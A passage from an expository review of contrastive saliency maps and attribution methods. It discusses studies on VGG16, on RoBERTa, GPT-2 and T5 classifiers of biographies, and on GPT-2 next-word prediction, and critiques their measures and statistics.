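Gu and colleagues also ran a check that needs no bounding boxes. Using a photograph of a toyshop, they made maps for eight neurons in a hidden layer of VGG16 instead of for classes. The LRP maps were almost identical, but the contrastive maps highlighted different toys, including a lion, a gorilla and a panda. Two of the contrastive maps were similar, both centred on a tiger. When the researchers covered the spot that a map ranked highest, the activation of that map's neuron often fell the most. This is a single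 photograph, but it suggests that subtraction can separate objects that the network treats separately.

### Locating an object or locating a distinction

Wang and Wang seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They write that maps of the logit locate objects better, while maps of the probability show the contrast between classes, and that users should choose according to their needs. They support the claim about location with example maps of birds, but their main paper doesn't test it with a pointing game or any other numerical measure.

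The findings are compatible. When a zebra stands next to an elephant, the evidence for each class is in a different place, so subtracting the elephant's map from the zebra's leaves the zebra highlighted. When a single bird could belong to either of two species, most of the evidence for both is on the same body. A correct contrastive map highlights only the evidence that distinguishes the species, so it leaves out most of the body even though the body is part of the object.

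How much lower a contrastive map scores depends on the measure. Suppose a bird covers 40 cells of a heat map and only four of them, on the neck, separate the two species. An ordinary map that marks the whole bird matches its outline perfectly. A contrastive map that marks only the neck covers 10% of the bird, even though it is exactly right. In the basic pointing game, both maps score a hit because the neck is inside the box. A contrastive map that wrongly marked the tail would also score a hit.

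A correct contrastive map can miss the object's bounding box if the deciding evidence is in the background. Suppose a network has learned that one seabird usually appears over open water and a similar one on cliffs. The evidence from the birds' bodies cancels, and the strongest remaining score is on the water or the rock. The ordinary map would still peak on the bird and score a hit. A contrastive map can also miss because of error, if the evidence left after subtraction is weaker than the remaining noise. The pointing game scores both kinds of miss the same.

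A better test would use boxes around the parts that distinguish two classes. The bird dataset CUB-200 includes the positions of body parts, so one could check whether a map contrasting one species with another peaks on the parts that differ according to a field guide. Even then, a mismatch might mean only that the network uses a trait the field guide omits.

### Do people give contrastive reasons?

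Researchers often recommend contrastive explanations on the grounds that people explain things that way. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested this on text, where people can simply mark the words that serve as reasons. They used four English datasets:

- film reviews (SST2), labelled positive or negative
- other sentences (DynaSent), which also include neutral ones, though the study treats them as a two-class task
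- 10,000 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians
- 10,000 Wikipedia abstracts about animals in eight biological classes

For the biographies and the animals, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 in three sizes each. They made the maps with a version of LRP adapted to these networks, with gradient × input, and with the gradient norm, which measures the size of a word's gradient and ignores its sign. The contrastive maps explained the logit difference.

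In 100 of the biographies, some people marked the words that answer why the text describes the person as, say, a nurse, and others marked the words that answer why it describes the person as a nurse rather than a physician. Three people answered each question for each biography, and the researchers kept the words that a majority chose. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

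The contrastive reasons averaged 4 words, compared with 8 for the non-contrastive ones. In a surgeon's biography, for example, people marked "medical degree" only when the question named no other occupation. Agreement between the two sets of reasons ranged from 0.4 to 0.73 across occupations, similar to the agreement among people who answered the same question. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively by default.

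The difference in length limits how high this agreement could be. In a 60-word biography, if the 4 contrastive words were all among the 8 ordinary ones, kappa would still be only 0.63. The contrastive group may therefore have chosen the most specific of the ordinary words. The instructions encouraged this by telling that group to leave out words that fitted the other occupation. The researchers also screened the contrastive group in a pilot, partly by how well its members agreed with each other, so comparing agreement levels is less fair.

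Contrastive and ordinary maps matched the human reasons about equally. For the medium-sized models with LRP, overall agreement differed by at most 0.06 in most comparisons, whichever question people had answered. Contrastive maps were no closer to contrastive reasons than ordinary maps were. Physicians were an exception: agreement was low throughout, and the ordinary maps matched somewhat better. Physicians' biographies contain few words that identify the profession, whereas a dentist's nearly always contains "dental" or a similar word.

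For this comparison, the researchers took as many top-scoring words from each map as people had marked. This is reasonable, but it removes any difference in how many words the maps highlight, and the number of words was the clearest difference between the two kinds of human reasons.

The study has no test of faithfulness, such as deleting the top-scoring words and measuring the logit difference. Agreement with people cannot replace such a test, as one of the study's results shows. The models' five highest-scoring words sometimes included gendered words, particularly for nurses and surgeons, the occupations with the most uneven gender balance in the data. No human reason included a gendered word. If a model uses "she" as evidence for "nurse", a faithful map has to disagree with the annotators.

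### Why two-class tasks show no difference

Eberle and colleagues tested one RoBERTa model on the sentiment datasets and found an agreement of 0.99 between contrastive and ordinary LRP maps. They suggest that with two classes, ordinary LRP already compares one class with its only alternative.

The way classifiers learn supports this. With two classes, the usual loss pushes the last-layer weights for "positive" and "negative" by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the weights start small, they end up nearly opposite, so $z_f \approx -z_t$ and

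$$z_t - z_f \approx 2z_t.$$

For a method such as gradient × input, the contrastive map is then the ordinary map with every score doubled, which changes neither the ranking nor the correlation. The 0.99 is therefore expected from any two-class model trained this way and provides little evidence about contrastive maps in general.

With more classes, the result depends on how much evidence the target and the foil share. If their single-class maps have equal length and cosine similarity $c$, the cosine similarity between the target's ordinary map and the contrastive map is

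$$\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}.$$

It is 1 when the two classes' maps are exact opposites, 0.71 when they are unrelated, and only 0.07 when $c$ is 0.99. High agreement between ordinary and contrastive maps thus suggests that there was little shared evidence to remove, or that the foil's map was weak. Eberle and colleagues report these rank correlations:

| Model | Biographies: small | Medium | Large | Animals: small | Medium | Large |
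|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The formula is only a rough guide here because a rank correlation is not a cosine similarity, but the RoBERTa figures are far above what lookalike classes would produce. The maps also differed more when the model's top two classes had similar probabilities, which fits the formula because the foil's evidence is then likely to be stronger. In one biography of a nurse, the top-scoring word was "worked" in the ordinary map and "abortion" in the contrastive one.

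T5 is an exception to the paper's summary that the two kinds of map hardly differ. It produces its answer as a word, so the alternatives to "nurse" are the rest of its vocabulary instead of four other occupations. Evidence that the answer should be an occupation might raise the scores of both "nurse" and "surgeon", and subtraction would remove that evidence. Eberle and colleagues do not test this, but they think contrastive maps are particularly useful for models that generate text. They also caution that dentist and psychologist are very different occupations, and that datasets with hundreds of closely related labels might give different results.

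### Predicting a language model's next word

When a language model chooses the next word from tens of thousands, much of the evidence for one word also supports others. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary map usually gives the highest score to the last word, "from", because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" also fit. The contrastive map marks "dog" when it explains why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

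They first compared maps with grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" is what rules out "herself", so a map for that choice should rank it high. They tested 12 such patterns with the gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure, which blanks out one word at a time and measures how the output changes. Their score averages one divided by the rank of the first relevant word, so it is 1 if that word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second:

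| Method | GPT-2: ordinary | GPT-2: contrastive | GPT-Neo: ordinary | GPT-Neo: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The contrastive version did better every time, but random scores reached 0.58 and 0.59 because guessing often works in such short sentences. For GPT-2, the advantage tended to be larger when the relevant word was further from the gap, and it was clear only when GPT-2 preferred the grammatical word. This is not a defect in the maps, because a model that chose "herself" may not have used "teenagers", in which case a faithful map would not highlight it.

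Yin and Neubig also checked how the maps vary with the foil by grouping 10,000 foils according to how similar their maps were. With "he" as the target, one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other female pronouns, and with a singular noun as the target, plural nouns formed a group. Lists of the nearest words in the model's vocabulary space did not separate gender or number as cleanly. At least in these examples, the maps change with the foil in a way that matches known linguistic distinctions.

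Their main test of usefulness asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The 20 word pairs were easy to confuse, and GPT-2 was right in half of the examples. The students gave 4,000 answers, 800 for each condition:

| Map shown | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Maps rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
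| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrast added 13 correct guesses out of 800 for gradient × input and 12 for erasure. Yin and Neubig report both gains as statistically significant, using a model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs. This adjustment can matter because each student saw only one kind of map for a given pair. Without it, each gain is about 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.4, so the evidence is weaker than "significant" suggests. Most of the gain came from examples where GPT-2 was wrong, and students still guessed correctly on those only slightly more than half the time.

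Making the erasure maps contrastive changed the students' opinion of the maps much more than it changed the students' accuracy. They found the contrastive maps useful 65% of the time, compared with 47% for the ordinary ones. They were also better at telling when a contrastive map helped. With contrastive erasure, they were right 71% of the time when they called the map useful and 54% of the time when they did not. With ordinary erasure, the figures were 66% and 61%.

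Xie and colleagues found a far larger benefit for images, but the students in their study matched maps to labels. That task tests whether the maps fit people's ideas of the labels, and it is easier than predicting what a model will do.

In the GPT-2 study, the students did worst on "son" and "brother", "fast" and "super", and "black" and "green", which are often interchangeable. Most of their mistakes occurred where nothing in the sentence favoured one word over the other. In such cases, the two words share nearly all the evidence, so a correct contrastive map shows almost nothing, whichever method produces it.
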